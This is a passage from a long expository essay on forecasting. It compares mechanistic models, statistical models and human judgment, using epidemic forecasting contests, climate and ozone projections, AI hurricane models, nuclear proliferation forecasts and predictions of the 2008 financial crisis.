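Most contests run through *forecast hubs*, which collect forecasts from many teams every week in a standard format, usually for one to four weeks ahead. The hub combines them into an *ensemble*, often by taking their median. The CDC has run a flu contest called FluSight almost every season since 2013–14, and during the COVID-19 pandemic researchers set up hubs for the United States, for Germany and Poland, and for Europe.

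Teams state a median and a set of ranges around it. Hubs usually score these with the *weighted interval score*, for which lower is better. Suppose a range from l to u should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its interval score, IS, is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the range).

A forecaster pays for a wide range but also pays for a miss, and the charge for a miss is steeper when the range was meant to be safer. With a median m and K ranges, the full score is

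WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½).

For example, a forecaster expects 1,000 cases, with a 50% range of 900 to 1,100 and a 90% range of 700 to 1,300. If 1,200 cases appear, the 50% range scores 200 + 4 × 100 = 600. The 90% range contains the result, so it scores only its width, which is also 600. After weighting, the total is (100 + 150 + 30)/2.5 = 112. A rival who was certain of 1,000 would score 200, the size of the error. If exactly 1,000 cases had appeared, the rival would have scored 0 and the cautious forecaster 32.

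The score is in units of cases or deaths, so researchers usually divide it by the score of a reference forecast. A ratio below 1 means the forecast did better than the reference.

### Cases and deaths

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), tested a crowd of 32 people against models for 21 weeks from October 2020. They ran two models based on simple epidemiology and did not adjust the output by hand. The renewal model estimated R from recent data and held it constant. The convolution model forecast only deaths, using cases already reported. They compared the crowd and both models with an ensemble of about five models from other teams.

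Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, repeated the contest for 13 weeks in the summer of 2021 with 90 participants. Some of them forecast R instead of cases and deaths, and a model was used to convert their forecasts into cases and deaths. The study also scored forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional errors. On that scale, forecasting 2,000 cases when there are 1,000 gets about the same penalty as forecasting 200,000 when there are 100,000.

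The table gives scores for forecasts two weeks ahead. The ensemble of models scores 1 throughout.

| Contest | Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Germany and Poland | Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Germany and Poland | Convolution model | not forecast | 1.22 |
| UK, ordinary scale | Crowd | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| UK, logarithmic scale | Crowd | 0.96 | 0.99 |
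| UK, ordinary scale | Crowd's R, run through a model | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| UK, logarithmic scale | Crowd's R, run through a model | 0.93 | 1.98 |

In Germany and Poland the crowd beat both the ensemble and the renewal model on cases at every horizon from one to four weeks, in large part because it avoided very large errors. When German cases stopped rising in November 2020, every method overshot, and the renewal model overshot most because it continued the exponential growth. The human forecasters adjusted fastest, perhaps because they knew that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its criteria for testing on 11 November. These changes were a real broken leg, in Meehl's sense, and could affect the model's forecasts only through the case counts. But the renewal model did slightly better than the others while cases were growing in October and December, when the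 crowd and the ensemble forecast too few cases.

The result is not clear evidence against reasoning from mechanisms. The crowd's forecast averaged several people's forecasts, which cancels some individual errors, while the renewal model was a single model. The ensemble mixed mechanistic and statistical models. Most of the crowd came from an epidemic-modelling centre in London, so many of its members understood transmission well. The crowd was small, with a median of six forecasters per question, and the only two people who took part every week also wrote the study. It was also badly overconfident. Its 90% ranges contained only 55% of case counts two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

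Deaths suit a mechanism better because they follow cases after a delay. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already tested positive. The convolution model calculates the expected deaths on day t as

D(t) = f × [w₁C(t − 1) + w₂C(t − 2) + …],

where C is the number of cases reported on a day, f is the share of reported cases that end in death, and wₛ is the share of those deaths that come s days after the report. If f is 2% and a country reports 100,000 cases in a week, about 2,000 of those people will die, and a lockdown announced today will not change that. The back-calculation of AIDS cases from earlier HIV infections worked in the same way.

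Two weeks ahead, the convolution model predicted deaths slightly more accurately than the crowd. At three and four weeks it was less accurate than the crowd, because many of the relevant cases had not happened yet and it had to rely on the renewal model's forecasts of them. The renewal model did much worse on deaths because it used only past deaths, not cases. Knowing the delay between cases and deaths therefore helped more here than estimating R. The ensemble still beat both models and the crowd. Adding the convolution model to the ensemble would have improved it at every horizon, even though the convolution model was less accurate on its own.

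The British contest differed from this pattern. The crowd and the ensemble scored about the same, and which came first depended on the scoring scale. On the ordinary scale, a few forecasts made near the July peak in cases dominated the scores, while the logarithmic scale gave more weight to the weeks when forecasters underestimated the rise. The crowd and the ensemble were also not fully independent, because the official ensemble included one of the crowd's forecasts.

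The share of cases that ended in death was probably changing too, because vaccination and a shift towards younger patients lowered it. This made knowing the delay between cases and deaths less useful for forecasting. After cases peaked on 17 July, all the methods eventually predicted a fall in deaths, but deaths kept rising slowly.

Models also showed no clear advantage in forecasting deaths in an American contest. In *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) pooled forecasts from 404 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open in the first half of 2021 and compared them with the US hub's ensemble of up to 48 models. On cases, the average error was 33.5% for the crowd and 32.8% for the ensemble. On deaths, it was 7% for the crowd and 10% for the ensemble. There were only six forecasts of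 each, too few to tell which method was better. But both were far more accurate on deaths than on cases, which suggests that knowing about the delay between cases and deaths helps forecasters whether or not they put it in an equation.

### When a mechanism only repeats the trend

*A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues, 2023) tested two renewal models against three statistical models built without knowledge of disease. The models forecast cases one and two weeks ahead in six US states over the first year of the pandemic. The statistical models were at least as accurate overall. One of them, a Gaussian process, which is a flexible method of fitting curves, had the lowest average error in all six states, but its lead over one of the renewal models was not statistically significant two weeks ahead. The statistical models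 were also better at predicting the weeks in which cases would rise by more than 25%.

The arithmetic of a renewal model helps explain this. If cases double every six days, as in the Wuhan example, R is about 2.2 when a week separates one infection from the next and about 1.8 when the gap is five days. But a model that holds R constant and forecasts with the same gap it used to estimate R will predict a doubling every six days either way. The biological knowledge, here the length of the gap, affects the estimate of R but cancels out when the model projects cases, so the forecast depends on the trend, which statistical methods are good at measuring.

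This result therefore has little bearing on mechanistic models that use information beyond the total case count. The estimate of Wuhan's hidden outbreak was based on travellers who fell ill abroad, forecasts of Alpha used separate counts for each strain, and the RSV models used the number of children who had missed infection. Banholzer and colleagues also expect mechanistic models to remain useful for questions about vaccines and new variants. Their test was retrospective. It used data that authorities had since corrected and compared the best-scoring version of each model, two advantages that forecasters working in real time don't have.

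*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that no type of model won consistently, though ensembles did better overall. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic ones in the earlier seasons, when teams forecast flu-like illness, but there has been no consistent difference in the more recent seasons, when teams have forecast hospital admissions.

Many models of every type fail to beat a forecast of no change. The FluSight baseline repeats the previous week's number of admissions. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), only six of 23 models beat it in 2021–22. The US COVID-19 hub found that about two-thirds of the models it scored on deaths beat a similar baseline. Such baselines are hard to beat on average because ordinary weeks far outnumber turning points.

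### Where Ebola will appear next

During an outbreak, officials need to know which places are at risk as well as how many cases to expect. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts and models could forecast where cases would occur in the eastern DRC between November 2019 and March 2020, as the large outbreak there was ending. The researchers interviewed 15 Ebola experts, more than half of them from the WHO. For each local health zone, an expert divided 20 chips, each worth 5% probability, among ranges of possible case counts for the next month.

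The team also built two models. In both, new infections in a zone depended on recent cases there and in other zones. The *gravity model* set the strength of the link between two zones at

(population of one × population of the other) / distanceᵏ,

and estimated k from the previous 60 days of data. The *adjacency model* allowed the virus to spread only between neighbouring zones. The team then used the Brier score to judge the probabilities that each zone would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases.

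The gravity model ranked ahead of every expert at forecasting whether a zone would have at least two cases, and the adjacency model also did better than the experts overall. At higher thresholds, the models and the averaged experts were about equal. All of them scored better at those thresholds, partly because zones rarely reached them. Only two of the 27 zone-month combinations in the main survey between December and March had 20 cases or more, so someone who knew nothing about Ebola could have earned a Brier score of 2/27, or 0.07, by always answering 0%.

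The experts tended to overestimate how many zones would have a few cases and underestimate how many would have many. Twelve of the 15 experts showed this bias over the whole study, while the models showed no consistent bias. In December the experts gave the zone of Mandima a 72% chance, on average, of at least two cases, and it had none. In January they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. The models were also slightly better at ranking zones by risk. For January they ranked Beni as higher risk than Mandima at the middle thresholds, while the experts did the reverse, so a team with one spare vaccination unit would have done better to follow the models.

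The experts did better than the models in March, when no zone reported a case. The experts had broadly expected this, while the models performed badly. The experts also did better every month in zones outside the main survey, where they could nominate any place they thought was at risk. That advantage probably came more from ruling out quiet zones than from spotting new flare-ups. When an expert didn't nominate a zone, Munday and colleagues counted that as a forecast of 0%, and nearly all of those forecasts were right. Only two of these zones, Butembo and Katwa in December, reached two cases. Two of the ten experts interviewed nominated them, while seven nominated Oicha, which stayed below two.

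The experts and the models did not have equal information. Some interviews took place up to two weeks before the month began, while the models used data up to just before it began, but the experts could have seen the models' forecasts on a public website. Overall, the two sides performed about equally well, and no individual expert beat the average of all the experts over the whole period. The models had a practical advantage because they could cover 169 zones without telephone interviews.

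### Missing the peak

Forecasts that combine many models still have trouble with turning points. The FluSight ensemble ranked seventh of 39 models in 2025–26 and was one of 12 that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). But even its 95% ranges did not capture the steep rise in hospital admissions in late December or the fall in mid-January.

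*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany* (Schienle, 2026) reports that most models beat simple benchmarks in the 2024/25 season, but many predicted a peak that was too low and too early. Some predicted that severe respiratory infections in hospital would peak in late January, but the peak came in mid-February. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models. In November 2020, models had made the opposite timing error by predicting that the rise would last longer than it did, so a forecaster cannot correct them simply by assuming an earlier peak.

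In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025), 114 public health officials had five minutes per question to forecast Pennsylvania's 2024/25 flu season. They did better than a simple model at predicting which type of flu would dominate, giving a 25% probability to the correct range for the H3 type's share, compared with the model's 6%. Both missed the size of the peak in weekly hospital admissions, with the officials giving 5% to the correct range and the model 7%. The peak was 4,318, more than three times the highest of the previous three seasons, and several officials said they had started from those seasons. The study covers only one state and one season, so it can't show which method is better in general.

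Before each winter, the CDC also publishes an outlook that draws on expert opinion. Its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. Errors for separate diseases can cancel out in a total, much as errors cancelled out in the public's forecasts of British COVID-19 deaths.

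### Combining people and models

A hybrid forecast uses human judgment and a model for the parts of the problem each handles better. In *Chimeric Forecasting*, McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) asked people on Metaculus when hospital admissions for flu would peak in ten US states in the 2023/24 season, and how high the peak would be. They fed the answers and the weekly admissions into an epidemic model descended from Kermack and McKendrick's, then compared it with the same model trained on admissions alone.

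The hybrid was better than the model alone at forecasting weekly admissions more than four weeks ahead, particularly when the peak was still at least five weeks away. Early in a season, admissions show how fast flu is spreading but not how many people can still catch it, so the model alone tended to assume a very large number and predict explosive growth. A human forecast of the peak implies a smaller number, which makes the modelled epidemic slow down sooner. But this slowdown made the hybrid less accurate than the model alone one to four weeks ahead near the peak, when growth really was explosive.

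Four weeks before the peak, the people's own forecasts of its date and height were about as good as the hybrid's. The model added a forecast for every week of the season, based on those two guesses.

In the British COVID-19 contest, the hybrid worked the other way round, with people forecasting R and a model converting it into cases and deaths. Its case forecasts were about as accurate as those people made directly, but its death forecasts were roughly twice as bad as the ensemble's. Participants could see the cases their R implied but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the model's assumption about how many cases would be fatal. A hybrid can therefore be less accurate than people's direct forecasts if it prevents them from correcting the part of the model that is wrong.

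### Horizon, target and the first weeks

The best method depends on what is being forecast and how far ahead. To forecast cases one or two weeks ahead, a forecaster can start with the trend and adjust it for changes not yet in the data, such as a new lockdown. A model with a constant R adds little to that. For deaths, a delay model is a good starting point as long as the deaths come from cases already reported and the fatality ratio is stable. Beyond about a month, the number of susceptible people and their future behaviour matter more. The evidence for combining a model with human judgment at that range is promising but comes mainly from one flu season.

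These rules come mostly from epidemics with months or years of data. At the start of an outbreak, there is hardly any trend to extend, and few studies have scored competing methods at that stage. Familiarity with the disease may matter. For example, Bosse and colleagues describe an older contest in which human forecasters beat computer models on two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than the models on chikungunya in 2014–15, when the disease was new to the Americas.

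The closest thing to a test of an outbreak's first weeks is a study of mpox, a viral disease that began spreading quickly outside its usual range in May 2022. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people on Metaculus, starting within two weeks of the first reported case in London. Most people forecast too small an outbreak, and the value they thought most likely tended to stay close to the latest count. McAndrew and Reich's experts also made low forecasts for COVID-19 in early 2020.

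The crowd's combined forecast nevertheless beat three simple models when forecasting two to eight weeks ahead. One model assumed no change, another extended a linear trend, and the third assumed steady doubling. At one week ahead, the no-change model beat the crowd.

Part of the crowd's success may have been accidental. Metaculus asked some of the questions on a logarithmic scale, which produced ranges with very long upper tails that happened to include the large numbers people had not considered likely. The lower ends of the ranges were sometimes impossible. A week before the deadline for a question about total cases in Canada, the crowd gave a 10% chance to a total below 38, although Canada had already reported 260.

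None of the three models represented transmission, so the study does not show whether one that did would have beaten the crowd. A useful model might have included the sexual networks through which mpox was mainly spreading, or the number of infections that doctors had missed. The contests have tested mechanistic forecasts mostly on mature epidemics, where the trend already contains much of the information in a simple model. They have barely tested such forecasts in the first weeks of an epidemic, when measuring something other than the case count should help a forecaster most.

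## Climate, storms, nuclear weapons and finance

In an epidemic, it is hard to separate biology from human behaviour because people react to the disease as it spreads. Human behaviour is easier to separate out in other fields. People decide how much carbon dioxide enters the air but cannot change how strongly the gas absorbs heat. A nuclear weapon requires both the engineering to build it and a government that wants it, while a financial crisis depends almost entirely on what people decide to lend, borrow and sell. Mechanistic forecasts have been most reliable for physical processes, but they have sometimes failed there too. In hurricane forecasting, a model that learned from past weather has outperformed models built on explicit physics.

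### Predicting warming without a warming trend

In 1970 scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades, so extending the temperature trend would have produced a flat or falling line. The first modellers to project future temperatures mostly expected global warming anyway, because they calculated temperatures from carbon dioxide levels.

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth sends back towards space. If its concentration rises, the planet loses less heat than it receives, and it warms until the two balance again. Climate scientists call the initial imbalance *radiative forcing* and measure it in watts per square metre. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so

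warming = S × ln(C/C₀) / ln 2.

Here C₀ is the starting CO₂ concentration, C is the later one and S is the warming from one doubling. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated how heat moves through a single column of air and found that S was about 2.4°C. The concentration rose from about 326 parts per million in 1970 to 370 in 2000. With S at 2.4°C, the formula gives 0.44°C of warming over those 30 years without using any past temperature trend. The actual warming was roughly half a degree.

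*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with temperatures up to 2017. It counted a projection as consistent with the record if the 95% interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four had too much warming and three had too little. The paper also scored each projection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69, so a typical projection missed by about 31% of the actual warming.

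These were scenario projections, because each assumed a future path for greenhouse gases that climate physics cannot predict. To test the physics separately, the team calculated how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

TCR, or transient climate response, is roughly the warming that has occurred by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have fully warmed in response. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

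The correction makes a large difference to the projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988 and presented to Congress. The middle of his three scenarios, which he thought was perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But its forcing rose 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because Hansen assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced about 21% too much warming for a given forcing. His emissions assumptions therefore account for roughly half of the error, and the rest is within the uncertainty of the observations.

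The rise from 10 to 14 overstates how much the correction improves the projections as a group, because their average score was 0.69 both before and after it. Some probably passed the second test because it is more lenient, since uncertainty about the actual forcing widens the intervals. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, attributes most of this uncertainty to aerosols, the fine particles that mostly cool the planet. The method also fails when forcing stops rising. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing levels off after 2000, but temperatures keep rising because the oceans are still warming in response to the earlier rise, so the implied response comes out too high.

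Several of the 1970s models were right partly by luck. They left out the delay caused by the oceans absorbing heat, which made their projected warming too high. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, as they do in the calculation above for 1970 to 2000.

The 1970s projections are still the best evidence for the mechanism, because five of the seven matched later temperatures even though the recent trend at the time was cooling. All four projections from 1990 onwards also matched, but by then a forecaster could have done well by extending the warming of the previous two decades.

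### The missing reaction in the ozone layer

Halocarbons increased more slowly than Hansen assumed partly because governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the ones that destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned about this danger in 1974. Chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, hardly break down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in a cycle:

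Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is not used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Models built on such reactions predicted a gradual loss of ozone, mostly about 40 kilometres up. Between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences' best estimate of the eventual global loss varied between about 3% and 17% as laboratories revised the reaction rates.

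In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above its Halley station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, a loss that no model had come close to predicting.

The modellers had considered only reactions between gases. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone and, as gases, hardly react with each other. But in the Antarctic winter the stratosphere is cold enough for thin clouds to form, and the two compounds react quickly on the surface of the cloud particles:

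HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at that height within weeks.

Scientists reasoning from the mechanism had identified the right gases and the right kind of damage, but their forecasts of ozone loss were far too low for Antarctica. Modellers often estimate uncertainty by varying the inputs, in this case the reaction rates. That could not have revealed the problem, because the crucial reaction was missing from the equations. Halley's October ozone readings were already falling in the late 1970s, and anyone extrapolating that decline would have expected a severe loss before the modellers did.

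### Learning from 5,000 storms

Weather forecasters also have well-tested physics, but unlike the ozone modellers they have thousands of past cases to learn from. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how air, warmth and moisture move between them. A hurricane's track depends mostly on large air currents, which large boxes can represent, but its strength depends on small-scale processes near its core, so forecasters have relied on separate models with much smaller boxes to predict it.

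Google DeepMind's WeatherNext model forecasts both without having the equations programmed into it. Its developers trained a neural network on almost 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The network predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its three-day forecasts of storms in 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that had previously taken about a decade.

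The model has also done well in real time. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, by 6 September 2026, its five-day track forecasts had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30%. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones. The best strength forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

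The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of DeepMind's research. Track errors leave little room for bias, though, because they measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions. A more important limitation is that the figures leave out the leading European models, both the physics-based one and its AI counterpart.

The official forecasters could see DeepMind's output before issuing their own forecasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, notes that the center began using the model in its forecasts in 2025. So specialists who adjusted a good model ended up with larger track errors than the model, much as Meehl warned. But Lowry explains that the center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six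 hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, had the smallest errors but initially jumped far more than the official ones.

Learned patterns can beat explicit physics here partly because conventional models only approximate the physics. Individual clouds are smaller than most of the grid boxes, so modellers represent them with simplified rules, and errors in these rules build up over a forecast. A network trained on enough examples can learn the clouds' combined effect directly. This may not fully explain the accuracy of DeepMind's model, which uses data with a resolution of 28 kilometres, much coarser than scientists thought a good forecast of storm strength would need. Google DeepMind calls the reason for the accuracy an open research question.

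The success of AI weather models also doesn't clearly show that data beat mechanisms, because the data already contain some of the physics. The models train largely on reconstructions of past weather, which meteorologists produce by feeding observations into a physics-based model.

A learned model may still fail in conditions unlike its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining FourCastNet, another AI weather model, on data without hurricanes of Category 3 or above. The retrained model forecast ordinary weather as well as before but could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

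*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites this concern but finds that, across 178 tropical cyclones, the two AI models in operational use beat the European physics-based forecasts by a wider margin near the cyclones than worldwide. Severity alone is therefore not a problem for AI models if their training data contain enough severe weather.

Plentiful training data does not guarantee a good model either. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models have persistently underestimated storm strength. According to Lowry, the European AI model's strength forecasts in 2025 were worse than the historical average. But a correction introduced in August 2026 cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season.

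Someone forecasting a new pandemic is in much the same position as the version of FourCastNet trained without strong hurricanes. There have been far too few pandemics to learn from them as DeepMind's model learned from storms, so an explicit mechanism is more valuable for forecasting pandemics, even if it is only approximate.

### Who could build the bomb, and who did

Physics and engineering determine which countries can build nuclear weapons. Forecasts in the early 1960s relied heavily on lists of countries that would soon have the necessary reactors, scientists and money. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were at most seven by 1975, and there are nine today. The seven include India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal.

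The number of new nuclear states depends on more than capacity:

new nuclear states = capable states × share that try × share of those that succeed.

If 40 states are capable, one in five tries and half of those succeed, there will be four new nuclear states. A forecast based only on technical capacity would give 40. Many capable countries relied on an ally's protection instead or decided the weapons were not worth having. Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Kennedy was also using his figures to warn about what might happen if diplomacy failed. Most countries later signed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his warning may have helped prevent the spread he described.

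Specialists who considered motives and obstacles as well as capacity did better in a later test. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions, a subject in which nine of them specialized.

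India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability of change, equal to the rate at which changes occurred over the period. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so it is a hard baseline to beat.

| Questions | Specialists | Others | Base rate known in hindsight | Always "no change" |
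|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear weapons, all periods | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Borders, all periods | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they could tell the likely cases from the unlikely ones. On the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to changes that did not, while the others gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

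One forecaster said in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them". The forecaster saw South Asia and North Korea as exceptions, because nationalism there was stronger than the threat of sanctions, and judged that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea carried out its first test nine years later.

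Border specialists had no such advantage. They scored slightly worse than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped more with nuclear weapons because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the political conditions that move a border. A weapons programme also takes years and often leaves evidence that a specialist can follow. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might reproduce most of the nuclear specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active programme, whether it feels that its survival is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure could stop it. The border changes included Sudan's break-up and Russia's wars with Georgia and Ukraine. It is hard to think of an equally short list of questions that would have picked these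 out from the other candidates in 1997.

The study's biggest weakness is that all the nuclear changes came from three countries. Tetlock and colleagues found a highly significant advantage for specialists across 126 combinations of country and period, but forecasts for the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years are not independent. The advantage remained when they looked only at the harder cases, so it did not come just from ruling out countries like Sweden. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the results may not apply to faster events.

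The method was also crude. Specialists were self-identified, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. For a rare event, a forecast of 4% is very different from a forecast of zero, but this scale could not distinguish them.

In 1997 the specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. A single outcome cannot show whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky.

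### Who foresaw the 2008 crisis

The facts that decide a financial crisis are hard to observe beforehand because they are spread across millions of private loans, and people's confidence in those loans can collapse within days. After American house prices fell and the banking system nearly failed in 2008, many officials said that nobody had seen it coming. In *No One Saw This Coming*, Bezemer (2009) named twelve analysts who had publicly predicted a recession led by falling house prices. He argued that they shared an "accounting" view of the economy that the standard forecasting models lacked.

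An accounting model tracks who pays and owes money to whom. Every payment has a payer and a recipient, and one person's debt is another's asset, so the books of households, firms, banks and government must balance as a whole. Such a model can show when growth depends on borrowing. Suppose households earn 100 a year, borrow another 10 and spend 110. If they earn the same the next year but borrow only 5, they spend 105, about 4.5% less, even though their debt is still growing. Firms then sell less and may cut wages or jobs, which reduces spending further.

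The British economist Wynne Godley reasoned this way in 2006, when he warned that even a small slowdown in the growth of American household debt would lead to a long period of weak growth and rising unemployment starting before 2010. The standard models could not produce such a warning. One that Bezemer examined, sold by the firm Macroeconomic Advisers, had about 600 variables but none for debt or credit flows. The firm's chairman put the chance of a recession below 50% in September 2007, three months before one began.

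This shows that the standard models left out an important mechanism, but it is much weaker evidence that people who included that mechanism could forecast crises. Only three of the twelve analysts, Godley, Michael Hudson and Steve Keen, had explicit accounting models. Others drew on different theories that also emphasised debt or asset prices. The most precisely timed forecast came from Fred Harrison, who wrote in 2005 that the British property market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008. Prices peaked in the autumn of 2007. But Harrison is best known for the theory that property markets follow a cycle of about 18 years, which relies more on how often markets have turned in the past than on a calculation from debt.

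Some of the other predictions look less impressive on inspection. In 2001, Kurt Richebächer was already predicting a deep recession and said that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". Keen, who is on the list of successes, wrote in 2006 that Australia would be in recession long before it reversed its rise in debt, and might already be in one. Australia came through the global crisis without a recession, on the usual definition of two consecutive quarters of falling output.

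Bezemer wanted to avoid crediting analysts who predict crises so often that they are eventually right, so he required each analyst to have explained their reasoning, linked falling property prices to a recession, published the prediction themselves and given some indication of timing. He also argued that these analysts shared a way of thinking, whereas lucky guesses would have little theory in common. But a shared theory does not rule out luck, because if it makes everyone who holds it expect a crisis most of the time, they will all be right when one happens.

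Leaving out an analyst's failed forecasts can make a worse record look better. Suppose an analyst gave a 50% chance of a crisis in each of the eight years from 2001 to 2008, and one occurred only in the last. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.25. Someone who said 0% every year would have scored 0.125 despite missing the crisis, though their log score would have been infinite. If only 2008 were counted, the analyst would have the better Brier score.

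Accounting models are especially weak at predicting timing. They can show that borrowing cannot outgrow income forever, but the date of the reversal depends on when lenders and investors lose confidence. Bezemer notes that a debt-driven boom can last for years or even decades if debts start from a low level. A forecaster may therefore be confident that a boom will reverse but have little idea in which year.

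Economists also had more than one plausible crisis to worry about. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *macroeconomics predicted the wrong crisis* reports that before 2008 many economists focused on the "China problem", the imbalance between American borrowing and Chinese saving. An analyst could be right that debts were dangerous and still expect the trouble to start in the wrong place. Even the twelve forecasts that met Bezemer's criteria for success had to predict only a housing slump and a recession, not the run on banks and other lenders that made the crisis so severe.

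AIER, an American economic research institute, argues that a genuine forecasting method must keep predicting later cases. A fair test of accounting models would start with every analyst who used one, famous or not, and record what they predicted each year for each country. It would include countries where debt grew quickly and no crisis followed. Bezemer started from the crisis and looked for people who had predicted it, so his study cannot show how often the same reasoning led to false alarms.

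## When a mechanism can be trusted

Reasoning from a mechanism revealed Wuhan's hidden epidemic and predicted global warming when the recent trend was toward cooling. It also missed the ozone hole, and the CDC's 2014 Ebola projection was about 20 times too high. Five conditions explain most of the difference between successes and failures. A forecaster can check all five in advance, though the answer is often a matter of degree.

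### Condition 1: No missing part could reverse the result

Doctors have often adopted treatments because biology suggested that they should work, and controlled trials later showed that they did not. Supporters of evidence-based medicine therefore give reasoning from mechanisms little or no weight. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) argues that it can count as evidence, but only if it meets two standards. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and know how they behave under treatment. They must also allow for chance and for side effects that work in the opposite direction.

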